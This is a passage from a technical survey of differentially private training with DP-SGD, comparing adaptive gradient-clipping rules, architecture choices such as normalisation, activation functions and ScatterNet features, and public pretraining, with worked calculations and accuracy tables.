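Like the private count in the diagnostics section, this one uses a little of the budget. If each example counts as plus or minus one half instead of one or zero, its effect on the count is only 0.5. To keep the total noise multiplier at σ, the gradients then need

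σ_grad = (1/σ² − 1/(2σ_b)²)^(−1/2)

For σ = 1 and 100 users per round, this is 1.005, or 0.5% more noise. The percentage of extra noise rises as the privacy budget shrinks, because σ grows while σ_b is still set by the batch size. In the worked example, it is 0.07% at ε = 1 but about 5% at ε = 0.1, where σ goes from 124 to 130. Doubling σ_b would reduce the 5% to about 1%.

Tracking a separate threshold for each layer uses more of the privacy budget. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) found that adaptive per-layer thresholds remove the accuracy loss of fixed ones, and that tracking K thresholds uses a fraction Kσ²/(4σ_b²) of the budget. For 16 layers in the worked example, with the same σ_b, this fraction is 2.2% at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it would be 147%, more than the whole budget, so σ_b would have to be much larger.

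On five of six federated tasks, clipping to the median matched the best fixed C that Andrew and colleagues found afterwards. On CIFAR-100, both reached 55.1%. On the sixth, a Stack Overflow task, the median scored 51.5 against 56.1 for the best fixed threshold. Suitable thresholds ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the tasks, so a blind search would have to cover a wide range. These runs used very little noise. That noise level would correspond to ε = 5 only with a million users and much larger rounds, so the results do not show how the method behaves at ε = 1.

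#### Histograms of gradient lengths

*DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) releases a noisy histogram of the gradient lengths, which shows how much clipping removes, unlike a single quantile. Each example adds one to a single bar, so the sensitivity is 1, and the method splits the privacy budget between the histogram and the gradients. One variant sets C at a percentile of the histogram. The other chooses the C that minimises the expected squared error of the update, which is the noise variance, dσ²C²/B², plus an estimate of the clipping bias.

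Minimising squared error can lead to a very small clipping threshold C at small budgets. Suppose all gradients have length L and point the same way. Clipping then shortens their average by L − C, and the noise length in the worked example at ε = 1 is 6.1C. Minimising 37C² + (L − C)² gives C ≈ 0.026L, and the same calculation at ε = 0.1 gives C ≈ 0.0004L. Every gradient is much longer than these thresholds, so C only scales the update, as a learning rate does. The resulting tiny steps are harmless with Adam but would almost stop plain DP-SGD unless the learning rate were raised to compensate.

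Wei and colleagues tested at ε = 1 on MNIST and ε = 2 on the other datasets, and compared methods with and without counting the privacy budget used to tune the clipping threshold C.

#### Slack in the clipped gradients

*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains similar information without a separate release. A gradient with norm below C leaves part of that limit unused, and this unused part is called the slack. The method appends K extra coordinates to each clipped gradient and encodes the slack in them, while keeping the norm of the extended vector at or below C.

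With K = 5, a gradient of length 0.5C leaves half its allowance unused, so two of the extra coordinates are full, one is partly full and two are zero. A full coordinate can be as large as C/√5 without pushing the total length above C. At that size, a gradient of length zero fills all five coordinates and reaches a total length of exactly C, while the gradient of length 0.5C reaches about 0.84C.

DP-SGD sums the extended vectors and adds its usual noise to every coordinate. The privacy of Gaussian noise depends on the length of a contribution, not its number of coordinates, so ε is the same as for plain DP-SGD. After rescaling, the extra coordinates give roughly the fraction of the batch that lies below C/5, 2C/5 and so on. By the same arithmetic, the error in each fraction in the worked example would be about 0.8 percentage points at ε = 1 and 7 points at ε = 0.1. Averaging over several steps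 would reduce this error.

SlaClip adjusts its target during training, using the fractions of gradient norms near zero and near C. A fixed target of 50% can become unsuitable when many short gradients appear late in training. Zou and colleagues report that, in tuned comparisons at equal budgets, SlaClip had the best or second-best private accuracy in every setting and was less sensitive to the initial C.

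#### Signals from the weights

*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* adapts C using the model's weights instead of gradient statistics. Its method, WW-DP-SGD, periodically takes one weight matrix, fits a power law to its largest eigenvalues and smooths the fitted exponent over time. It raises C when the exponent is above 4 and lowers it when the exponent is below 4. The weights are already differentially private, so this uses no additional privacy budget. The weakness is that the link between the exponent and a good C is empirical, and the target range of 2 to 6 comes from observations of well-trained networks, whereas a network trained at ε = 0.1 is far from well trained.

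### Replacing the clipping rule

If C merges with the learning rate when clipping affects every gradient, one can make sure that it always does. Three rules rescale every gradient, whatever its length. For a gradient g and C = 1, the new lengths are:

- Automatic clipping: ‖g‖ / (‖g‖ + γ), with γ = 0.01
- DP-PSAC: ‖g‖ / (‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)), with r typically 0.1
- Adaptive sigmoid clipping (AdaSig): 2/(1 + e^(−α‖g‖)) − 1, with a slope α that changes during training

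All three lengths stay below 1, so the sensitivity and the noise are the same as for ordinary clipping. The rules differ mainly in how they treat short gradients.

| Original length | Ordinary clipping | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC | AdaSig, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

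#### Automatic clipping

Bu and colleagues argue that lengthening short gradients increases the signal without adding noise. The small constant γ keeps longer gradients slightly longer than shorter ones after rescaling. They prove that, when the gradient noise is symmetric, a positive γ lets the true gradient shrink to zero at the same asymptotic rate as in ordinary SGD. With γ = 0, the rescaled gradients can cancel and training can stall.

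The cancelling example from the diagnostics section shows how small this correction can be. At x = 1, where the gradients are 4 and −2, ordinary clipping and γ = 0 both give an average of zero instead of 1. With γ = 0.01 the average is 0.0012, so the model moves in the right direction but about 800 times too slowly. Raising γ to 1 increases the average to only 0.067.

The smallest budget Bu and colleagues report is ε = 2, for a classifier on pretrained features of CIFAR-10. Automatic clipping reached 92.70% accuracy there, and ordinary clipping reached 92.44%. At ε = 3, automatic clipping was ahead by 0.11 percentage points on MNIST and 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST.

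#### Per-sample weights

The objection to automatic clipping is that it amplifies short gradients, which often point the wrong way. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared single gradients with the batch average while training on MNIST at ε = 3. Long gradients were better aligned with the average, and short ones were almost perpendicular or opposed to it. The paper's rule, DP-PSAC, therefore gives very short gradients a weight near 1. With r = 0.1, no weight exceeds about 1.9, while automatic clipping with γ = 0.01 multiplies the shortest gradients by almost 100.

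The bound on the bias that remains after long training scales as 1/√r for DP-PSAC and 1/r for automatic clipping, and the proof does not assume symmetric gradients. The accuracy gains are small. On pretrained CIFAR-10 features at ε = 2, DP-PSAC reached 92.78%, automatic clipping 92.72% and DP-SGD 92.47%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 3, they reached 86.56%, 86.30% and 86.22%, respectively.

*Enhancing DP-SGD through Non-monotonous Adaptive Scaling Gradient Weight* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier rules neglect small gradients late in training, when they contribute significantly. Both positions can hold if small gradients are uninformative while the model still makes large errors but become informative once nearly all gradients are small. A model trained at ε = 0.1 probably never reaches that later stage.

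#### Adaptive sigmoid clipping

Moradi Kalarde, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Sigmoid Clipping for Balancing the Direction–Magnitude Mismatch Trade-off*, observe that only equal scaling of all gradients preserves the direction of their sum. But equal scaling makes the sum very short, because the longest gradient has to fit under the clipping threshold C. The slope α of their sigmoid controls the trade-off between preserving the sum's direction and preserving its length.

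In one example, the gradients are (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.08, 0.05), and the clipping threshold C is 0.1. Ordinary clipping shrinks only the first gradient, which turns the sum about 37° away from its true direction. AdaSig reduces this angle to 22° with α = 15 and to about 10° with α = 8. The sum also gets shorter, from 0.121 with ordinary clipping to 0.104 with α = 15 and 0.092 with α = 8.

After each step, AdaSig multiplies α by a constant slightly above or below 1, whichever should reduce the loss. This requires a second noisy vector the same size as the gradient. If the two vectors have noise multipliers σ_s and σ_r, the total privacy loss is that of a single release with noise multiplier (σ_s⁻² + σ_r⁻²)^(−1/2).

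Only the sign of the inner product of the two noisy vectors matters, but at small ε that sign is close to random. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, setting σ_r to ten times σ_s adds 0.5% to the gradient noise. Even if every gradient were aligned and as long as possible, the true inner product would then be about 0.07 standard deviations of the noise, so the sign would be right about 53% of the time. At ε = 1, the inner product is 4.5 standard deviations in the best case, but only 0.045 if both average vectors have a tenth of their maximum length. A fixed α chosen on public data would be more sensible at such budgets.

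### Scaling each direction separately

The methods above treat all parameters alike, although some gradient coordinates vary much more than others. AdaClip, by Pichapati and colleagues, gives each coordinate its own scale. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes the steps of AdaClip.

1. Subtract a running estimate m of the mean gradient from each per-example gradient, and divide each coordinate by its own scale b.
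2. Clip the result to length 1 and add noise.
3. Multiply by b and add m back.

The noise in each coordinate is then proportional to its scale bᵢ. Let sᵢ be the standard deviation of coordinate i across examples. If the rescaled gradient must have a mean squared length of 1, setting bᵢ² = sᵢ · Σsⱼ minimizes the total noise variance. Compared with using one common scale, this multiplies the variance by (Σsᵢ)² / (d·Σsᵢ²). The variance stays the same if all coordinates have the same standard deviation, but it falls to about 4% of its former value if one coordinate out of 100 has a standard deviation of 1 and the others 0.01.

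An extension replaces the separate scales with the full covariance matrix of the gradients, which also captures correlations between coordinates. This matrix has d² entries for d parameters, so large models need a low-rank approximation.

Either approach has to learn the shape of the gradients from noisy data or use extra privacy budget to measure it. In the worked example at ε = 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient is 0.004, while the average gradient is at most about 0.0006 in a typical coordinate. Running averages over many steps help only if the shape stays stable for that long. Andrew and colleagues also note that AdaClip has its own setting that is hard to tune. Xu and colleagues' method, described in the diagnostics section, reshapes the clipping region too, and its gains were small.

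### Small gains and saved tuning

These rules differ less from one another than baselines differ between papers, so reruns in a single setting are more informative. Bao and Bindschaedler reran automatic clipping against ordinary clipping. Automatic clipping scored 98.14% on MNIST and 86.72% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 98.15% and 86.65% for ordinary clipping, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the original experiments, automatic clipping had gained 0.11 and 0.32 points.

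Moradi Kalarde and colleagues ran five methods five times each on the same eight tasks. These are the test accuracies, in percent, on three of those tasks at ε = 3.

| Task | Ordinary | Quantile | Automatic | DP-PSAC | AdaSig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.27 | 86.28 | 86.20 | 86.35 | 86.68 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 61.49 | 61.53 | 61.21 | 61.93 | 62.54 |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned | 87.43 | 87.46 | 87.18 | 87.48 | 88.44 |

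Quantile tracking stayed within 0.05 points of ordinary clipping on all eight tasks, and automatic clipping was slightly below it on seven. AdaSig was best on all eight, by up to 2.35 points over the next method, but the team that ran the comparison also designed AdaSig. None of the comparisons above is an independent test of AdaSig, and the smallest budget it was tested at was ε = 3.

The stronger argument for these methods is that they need less tuning. Bu and colleagues estimate that removing C from the search cuts its computation to a fifth, since their grids had five values of C for every learning rate. If the search runs on private data, it also uses up privacy budget. Suppose five complete runs with different thresholds have to share a total of ε = 1. By the Gaussian formula, each run gets ε ≈ 0.4 and needs 2.2 times as much noise as a single run with the whole budget. The CIFAR-10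 baseline lost 5.75 points when ε fell from 1 to 0.5, so this search would lose more accuracy than any clipping rule in the table gains. Private selection procedures use less budget than running everything in full, but they still use some.

Automatic clipping saves tuning runs only for someone who would otherwise have searched over C on private data. Most published work tunes on the private data without counting those runs toward the privacy budget, as Bu and colleagues acknowledge. Fixing C at a small value and searching over the learning rate saves the same runs, and so does tuning on a similar public dataset. At ε of 1 or below, ordinary clipping with a small C is therefore a reasonable default, and automatic clipping is an equally simple alternative. Quantile tracking is most useful when the scale of the gradients is unknown, as in the federated tasks where it varied several hundredfold.

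### Thresholds that keep shrinking

Quantile tracking has a failure that average accuracy can hide. As a model learns to fit most of its examples, their gradients get shorter and the median gradient norm falls. The examples it still gets wrong have long gradients, but if they make up less than half of the batch, they cannot keep the median from falling. Clipping then shortens their gradients to the length of those from examples the model already fits well.

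With the data −3, −3 and 9 from the diagnostics section, the best value is x = 1. The gradients there are 4, 4 and −8, with a median length of 4, so clipping gives 4, 4 and −4 and x moves down. At x = −2 the gradients are 1, 1 and −11, and clipping gives 1, 1 and −1. The two matching examples outweigh the third at every point, and C shrinks towards zero as x approaches −3. At x = −3 the model fits the two matching examples exactly and the 9 has no effect. The loss there is 24, worse than the 22.1 from a fixed threshold of 1.

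This uses the exact quantile, which *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) analyses. The threshold can fall just as fast in the noisy version by Andrew and colleagues. If every gradient is shorter than C, the threshold loses about 10% per step and falls to a tenth of its value in 23 steps.

*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a lower limit on C to address the harm to minority groups. The threshold still follows the gradient lengths but never falls below this limit. In the same example, the limit determines how much the minority counts.

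| Lowest allowed C | Where x settles | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 24.0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 22.1 |
| 4 | −1 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 16.0, the minimum |

A limit of 8 removes the bias entirely but adds eight times as much noise as a limit of 1. At a small budget that may be too much noise, and a group can then lose accuracy to either bias or noise. Another option is a higher quantile, such as γ = 0.9. Any group that makes up more than a tenth of the batch and has the longest gradients will then keep the threshold high, though this also adds noise.

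Automatic clipping has no threshold to shrink, but it has the same problem. In this example with γ = 0.01, it settles at −2.99 because it scales the majority's tiny gradients up to nearly the maximum norm.

*SoftAdaClip* (2025) measured the gradients of four subgroups in one dataset under adaptive clipping. Their average lengths were between 1,103 and 1,309 before clipping and about 0.5 afterwards. The paper proposes replacing the hard cut-off with a smooth rule, and reports that this clips less and treats the groups more fairly. The smooth rule made little difference where the gradients were already short.

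Practitioners can detect the failure by logging C throughout training and checking the accuracy of each class or group on public or held-out data. The typical sign is a threshold that is still falling at the end of training while one group's accuracy stays flat. However, the lower limit also has to be set, which brings back part of the tuning that adaptive clipping was meant to remove.

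## Choosing an architecture that tolerates clipping and noise

The best network without privacy is often not the best one with it. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, compared an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier that used fixed image features, which need no training. Without privacy, the convolutional network reached 80.0% accuracy and the linear classifier 71.1%. At ε = 3, the linear classifier did better, with 67.0% accuracy against 59.2%.

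Without privacy, a network can train for as many steps as it needs, so the architecture that can eventually learn the most tends to perform best. A network trained with DP-SGD has to learn quickly from small, noisy updates. It also has to process each example separately, because otherwise clipping no longer limits how much one record can change an update.

### Normalisation that keeps examples separate

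Most image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation across the batch. This breaks DP-SGD's guarantee because each example's output depends on the others. Suppose a feature has the values 1, 3 and 8 for three images. Batch normalisation turns them into −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36. Without the third image, the first two become −1 and 1, and their gradients change too.

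With batch normalisation, removing one record can change the clipped gradients of the other B − 1 examples by up to 2C each. The sum can therefore move by up to (2B − 1)C instead of C, which is 8,191C for a batch of 4,096. Batch normalisation also stores running averages of the training data in the finished model, and DP-SGD adds no noise to them.

Group normalisation avoids both problems. It splits a layer's channels (feature maps) into groups and rescales each group to mean 0 and variance 1 using only that image's values, so it adds no privacy loss. Some normalisation is well worth having. In a test by Tramèr and Boneh with clipping but no noise, a linear classifier on fixed CIFAR-10 features reached 67.8% accuracy after 20 passes with group normalisation and 58.0% without normalisation. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) proposes a way to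 keep batch normalisation under DP-SGD and calls normalisation layers essential for robust private training.

Tramèr and Boneh also tried normalising the fixed features with statistics from the whole training set, which reached 70.7% in the same test. Computing these statistics uses some of the privacy budget. They clipped each image's vector of channel means, averaged the vectors and added Gaussian noise, then repeated this for the squared values to get the variances.

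These estimates add little noise to training, even at very small budgets. If 5% of μ², the squared Gaussian privacy parameter, goes to them, DP-SGD's noise multiplier rises by 2.6%. With 50,000 images and 243 channels of similar size, the error in each channel mean would be about 0.7% at ε = 1 and 6% at ε = 0.1.

Weight standardisation shifts and rescales each filter's weights to mean 0 and variance 1 before the network applies the filter. This also uses no privacy budget, because it depends only on parameters that are already private, not on the data. It probably helps because noise pushes the weights in random directions, which increases their norm over time, and standardising removes that growth. De and colleagues combined it with group normalisation in their CIFAR-10 runs.

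### Bounded activations

An activation function transforms each value that a layer produces. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues, 2020) found that the activations in the first layer of an MNIST network were about three times as large with DP-SGD as with ordinary SGD.

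A layer's gradient is the product of its incoming activations and the error signal coming back from the output. Larger activations therefore mean longer gradients, and clipping discards more of them. Papernot and colleagues replace ReLU with a bounded function, the tempered sigmoid:

φ(x) = s / (1 + e^(−Tx)) − o

Here s sets the range of the output, T the steepness and o the offset. Setting s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1 gives tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The last layer of their MNIST network receives 32 values, so with tanh its input has length at most √32, or about 5.7. The gradient of the layer's weights then has length at most √2 × √32 = 8, whereas with ReLU its length has no limit.

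Switching to tanh brought the activations back to about the size they have in non-private training. Papernot and colleagues tuned the network size, optimiser and learning rate separately for each activation function, and got these test accuracies.

| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD with ReLU | DP-SGD with tanh | ReLU without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.7 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
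| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

Without privacy, tanh and ReLU were about equally accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so tanh's gain on these datasets comes from how it behaves under clipping and noise. The networks had no normalisation layers, which also keep activations in range, so the gain may be smaller in networks that have them. The smallest privacy budget in these comparisons was 2.7, and Bao and Bindschaedler did not include tanh in their reruns.

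### The order of activation and normalisation

Residual networks consist of blocks that add their input to their output through a shortcut connection. Inside a block, the usual order is convolution, normalisation, then ReLU. Sander and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in noisy training using small-batch simulations, which need little compute, and found that a WRN-16-4 does much better on CIFAR-10 when ReLU comes before normalisation.

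Bao and Bindschaedler confirmed this at four privacy budgets, with three runs at each. The order normally used in non-private training did worst. Their baseline, the one in the earlier sections, already uses the reversed order.

| ε | Usual order: normalisation, then ReLU | Baseline: ReLU, then normalisation | Baseline order in the blocks, usual order in the shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.74% | 71.68% | 74.07% |
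| 1 | 43.10% | 52.75% | 52.96% |
| 0.5 | 40.51% | 47.00% | 47.51% |
| 0.1 | 25.64% | 32.19% | 32.57% |

Putting ReLU first raises accuracy by 5.9 to 9.7 points. The gain is 6.6 points at ε = 0.1, where augmentation gained almost nothing. The change requires no extra computation or privacy budget. Also changing the shortcut adds 2.4 points at ε = 8, but at most about half a point at ε = 1 and below. At ε = 0.1 it adds 0.38 points, well within the standard deviations of 1.24 and 0.92.

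One plausible explanation for the large effect is the mean of the values that each convolution receives, which is zero if normalisation comes last and positive if ReLU does. For normally distributed inputs, ReLU's outputs have a mean of 0.40, and that constant part makes up about a third of their squared length. It gives all the weights in a filter a gradient component with the same sign, which uses up part of the clipping limit without helping the filter detect a pattern.

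The order may also explain why the same paper had two ε = 1 baselines ten points apart, as noted in the first section. The average over 500 seeds was 42.45% at ε = 1 and 66.56% at ε = 8, close to the 43.10% and 65.74% for the usual order. The paper's literature survey describes the better order the wrong way round, but the table and its footnote give it correctly.

### ScaleNorm

*Differentially private training of residual networks with scale normalisation* (2022), by Klause and colleagues, adds an extra normalisation layer, ScaleNorm, after each residual block, because adding the shortcut can change the scale of the values. De and colleagues note that Klause and colleagues later combined ScaleNorm with De's techniques and reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 81.4% without ScaleNorm.

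Bao and Bindschaedler found a less consistent effect when they reran ScaleNorm at ε = 8.

| Network | Without ScaleNorm | With ScaleNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline order | 71.68% | 72.71% |
| Baseline order, usual order in the shortcuts | 74.07% | 72.95% |
| Usual order | 65.74% | 63.87% |
| Baseline order with augmentation multiplicity | 77.79% | 77.43% |

ScaleNorm raised the baseline's accuracy by about one point, less than the standard deviation of 1.2 points, and lowered accuracy in the other three networks. A reader who has already fixed the layer order has little reason to add it.

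### Fixed features that need no training

The early layers of an image classifier mostly learn to detect simple patterns such as edges. Tramèr and Boneh avoid spending privacy budget on learning these patterns by using a scattering network (ScatterNet), a fixed set of filters that Oyallon and Mallat designed in 2015.

1. Convolve each colour channel with wavelets, small wave patterns that respond to edges or stripes of a given size and direction. There are two sizes and eight directions.
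2. Take the modulus of each response. This keeps its strength and discards the exact position of the wave, so a small shift of the image changes little.
3. Convolve the results of the smaller wavelets with the larger ones, and take the modulus again. This captures how the strength of a pattern varies across the image, which describes texture.
4. Average everything over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels.

For each colour channel, this gives 81 maps: one averaged copy of the image, 16 from the first round of filtering and 64 from the second. Each map has 8 × 8 values, so the 3,072 numbers in a three-channel CIFAR-10 image become 15,552 features.

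The filters do not depend on the data, and the network processes each image separately, so computing the features uses none of the privacy budget. DP-SGD then trains only a linear classifier or a small convolutional network (CNN) on the features. In timings by Bao and Bindschaedler, one pass of this method took 0.12 times as long as one pass of DP-SGD on a WRN-16-4, not counting the time to compute the features once.

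#### Why fixed features help

Tramèr and Boneh found that their linear classifier's advantage over an ordinary CNN did not come from training fewer parameters. On MNIST, the classifier had more parameters than the CNN it beat (40,000 versus 26,000). On CIFAR-10, it had fewer (155,000 versus 551,000), but a CNN with 168,000 parameters did about as well as the larger one.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the benefit of ScatterNet features to faster learning. They trained each CIFAR-10 model with and without noise, always with clipping, at two learning rates. At the high rate, which suits training without noise, every model learned quickly without noise, but adding noise ruined training. At the low rate, which suits DP-SGD and is about ten times smaller, noise made little difference to any model. The ScatterNet models still learned quickly at this rate, with or without noise, while an ordinary CNN needs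 many more small steps than the privacy budget allows.

More private data also allows more training steps. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar images to CIFAR-10 and found that the ordinary CNN needed about ten times as much data to overtake the fixed features at ε = 3. A model trained on CIFAR-10 labeled the extra images, so the privacy guarantee in that test may be slightly weaker than stated.

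The fixed features also need less tuning. Even with the worst settings tried, the linear classifier scored 59.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, slightly above the ordinary CNN's best score of 59.2%. This matters at small budgets because tuning on private data uses up part of the budget.

#### Where the advantage ends

Without privacy, a linear classifier on these features reaches at most 71.1% accuracy and a small CNN 73.8%, so increasing the privacy budget soon stops helping. Bao and Bindschaedler reran the ScatterNet CNN on CIFAR-10 to compare it with the method of De and colleagues. The last column gives De and colleagues' published figures.

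| ε | ScatterNet with a CNN | De and colleagues, rerun | De and colleagues, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.88% | 56.80% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 66.96% | 62.90% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 69.74% | 69.45% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 72.40% | 78.74% | 81.4% |

At ε = 1, fixed features lead by about four points in both comparisons. They lose their lead near ε = 4 in the reruns and between ε = 2 and ε = 4 against the published figures. The ScatterNet CNN also beats the plain DP-SGD baseline by about eight points at ε = 1, a larger gain than augmentation gave at that budget.

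These sources do not test the features below ε = 1, but the noise calculation from the second section is encouraging. For a linear classifier with 155,530 parameters, the noise averaged over a run at ε = 0.1 is about 0.24 times the longest possible signal, compared with 1.0 for the WRN-16-4. An experiment would need to confirm that the lower noise improves accuracy, since parameter count did not explain the gains at ε = 3.

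ScatterNet also encodes assumptions about images, such as that a small shift or rotation does not change the label, so text or speech would need different features. Tramèr and Boneh considered other fixed features for images. One classifier used more than 10 million random features, and the high dimension hurt private training. A dictionary of image patches does better than ScatterNet when training is not private, but it learns from the training data at several stages, each of which would need a private version.

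*Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) examines harmonic networks, a compromise in which the filters are fixed waves of several frequencies and training only learns how to combine them. The paper also finds that features learned from outside data, which the next section covers, beat ScatterNet's.

### Smaller or larger networks

The case for small networks is that the noise vector's length grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. Papernot and colleagues add that clipping leaves less of the gradient for each parameter in a larger network. In the scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues, the best model size also falls as ε shrinks.

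However, De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 40-layer network, the kind of over-parameterised model that earlier researchers had expected to do badly. Tramèr and Boneh also found that their smaller CNN did no better than the larger one.

These findings are consistent with each other if extra parameters help when they speed up learning and hurt when they only add noise. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter halves the length of the noise vector, but it may also slow learning enough to cancel the benefit. None of these comparisons varies only model size at ε of 1 or below. The sensible test is to train models of two or three sizes at the intended ε, on a public dataset with as many examples as the private one.

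### Architecture search and vision transformers

Several teams have automated the choice of architecture. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design part of a CNN, which reached 68.33% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, according to Bao and Bindschaedler's survey. Remerscheid and colleagues built SmoothNet by testing components one at a time, and it reached 73.5% at ε = 7. For comparison, the ScatterNet CNN reached 69.3% at ε = 3 without a search, and De and colleagues reached 73.5% at ε = 4 with a standard network. Searching on private data also uses up privacy budget, as other tuning does.

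Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, suit DP-SGD in one respect because their usual layer normalisation works within a single example. Ertan and van Dijk trained a minimal version in three sizes without dropout, but their noise levels correspond to very large privacy budgets. Sander and colleagues compared vision transformers with residual networks on ImageNet and got their best result from a residual network designed to train without normalisation layers.

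*Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) trained vision transformers from scratch on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at several privacy levels. Its results need some care because it reports the best test accuracy at any point during training, and someone training a real model can't use the test set to choose when to stop. So far there is little reason to use a transformer at a small privacy budget without pretraining.

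### A test outside image classification

The same change of ranking occurs in medical image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation in several segmentation networks. The main measure is the Dice score, the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

On 100 lung scans of COVID-19 patients, Inf-Net, a network designed for such scans, scored highest without privacy. With DP-SGD, its score dropped by about 0.22, to 0.45. UNet++, a more general network, dropped by only about 0.11, to 0.50, which was the highest score with DP-SGD.

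The study also adds operations to the networks that fill small gaps in the predicted regions or remove stray specks. Like ScatterNet's filters, these operations have no trainable parameters. They raised the weakest private result on retinal scans by about 30%, but private results on lung scans stayed about the same or improved slightly. Most of these experiments used ε = 200, so they show that the ranking of architectures can change even with very little noise, but not which network would perform best at ε = 1.

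### What to try first at a small budget

The order below puts cheap changes with evidence at small ε first. Only the layer order has a test below ε = 1.

1. Replace batch normalisation with group normalisation. DP-SGD's guarantee does not hold otherwise, whatever the budget.
2. In a residual network, put ReLU before normalisation. Bao and Bindschaedler tested this down to ε = 0.1, where it gained 6.6 points over the usual order.
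3. For images, train a linear classifier and a small CNN on ScatterNet features. This is quick, needs little tuning and gained about four points over De and colleagues at ε = 1, the smallest budget tested. If a larger network can't beat it on a public dataset, the larger network is not worth its privacy budget.
4. Try tanh in place of ReLU, especially in a small network without normalisation layers. The smallest budget tested was 2.7.
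5. Try weight standardisation and two or three network sizes. De and colleagues used weight standardisation at budgets down to ε = 1, but as part of a larger set of changes.
6. Leave ScaleNorm and architecture search until last. The ScaleNorm reruns covered only ε = 8, and the searches above reported results at ε = 3 and 7.

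## Starting from a better initialisation

With fixed image features, a model does not have to learn simple patterns under noise. Pretraining goes further by starting private training from parameters that already fit other data. At small budgets, pretraining recovers more accuracy than any of the changes in the previous sections. But the privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, and researchers disagree about when that is acceptable.

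### Why the starting point matters more under noise

Pretraining usually helps ordinary training a little and private training a great deal. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with BLEU scores from Li and colleagues for language models that turn table entries into sentences. BLEU measures overlap with reference texts.

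| Starting point | No privacy | ε = 8 | Points lost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on public text | 69.46 | 63.19 | 6.27 |
| Random parameters | 65.73 | 24.25 | 41.48 |

Pretraining adds 3.73 points without privacy and 38.94 at ε = 8.

Ganesh and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two phases. A neural network's loss surface has many valleys, or basins, some much deeper than others. Training must first reach a good basin, then descend to its bottom. Near a random start, the gradient towards the best basin can be small, so noise easily sends the model into a worse one. Descending within a basin is close to a convex problem, which DP-SGD handles better. Pretraining on public data can find a good basin without noise, so the private data is needed only for the descent.

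They prove that this can happen by constructing a loss with p⁴ "basin" parameters and p "refining" parameters, for any whole number p. Each group has to match the mean of the data, but the refining parameters affect the loss only once the basin parameters are close to their target. The refining parameters' error is then multiplied by p.

Estimating a mean from n examples without privacy leaves an error of about 1/n. At ε = 1, privacy adds about k/n², where k is the number of parameters. With p public examples and p² private ones, the error is roughly 1/p from the public data and 1/p² + k/p⁴ from the private data.

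| Data | Error in the basin parameters | Weighted error in the refining parameters |
|---|---|---|
| p public examples | 1/p | p × 1/p = 1 |
| p² private examples, ε = 1 | p⁴/(p²)² = 1 | p × (1/p² + p/p⁴) ≈ 1/p |

An error of 1 does not shrink as p grows, so neither dataset is enough alone. Running gradient descent on the public examples and then DP-SGD on the private ones reduces the total error to about 1/p. More data of either kind would also work, so the theorem shows that a little public data can replace a lot of private data. A second theorem covers public data from a different distribution. However much there is, such data may carry no information about the refining parameters, but it can still locate the basin.

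The evidence from real networks is mixed at small ε. Ganesh and colleagues treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and allowed 200 passes over them, either before or after private training. Accuracy was highest when every public pass came first. In another test, they reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass over the private data. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 1, the figures were 46.7% and 46.3%, a difference within the error bars.

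They also compared three speech recognition models on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded speech. A model with public pretraining and 1,000 private steps ended in the same basin as a model trained without privacy. A model trained for 20,000 private steps from a random start ended in a different basin, about two and a half times as far from the non-private model. The budget was large (ε = 9.8), and the comparison lacks a second non-private model with a different random start, which might have ended in a separate basin too.

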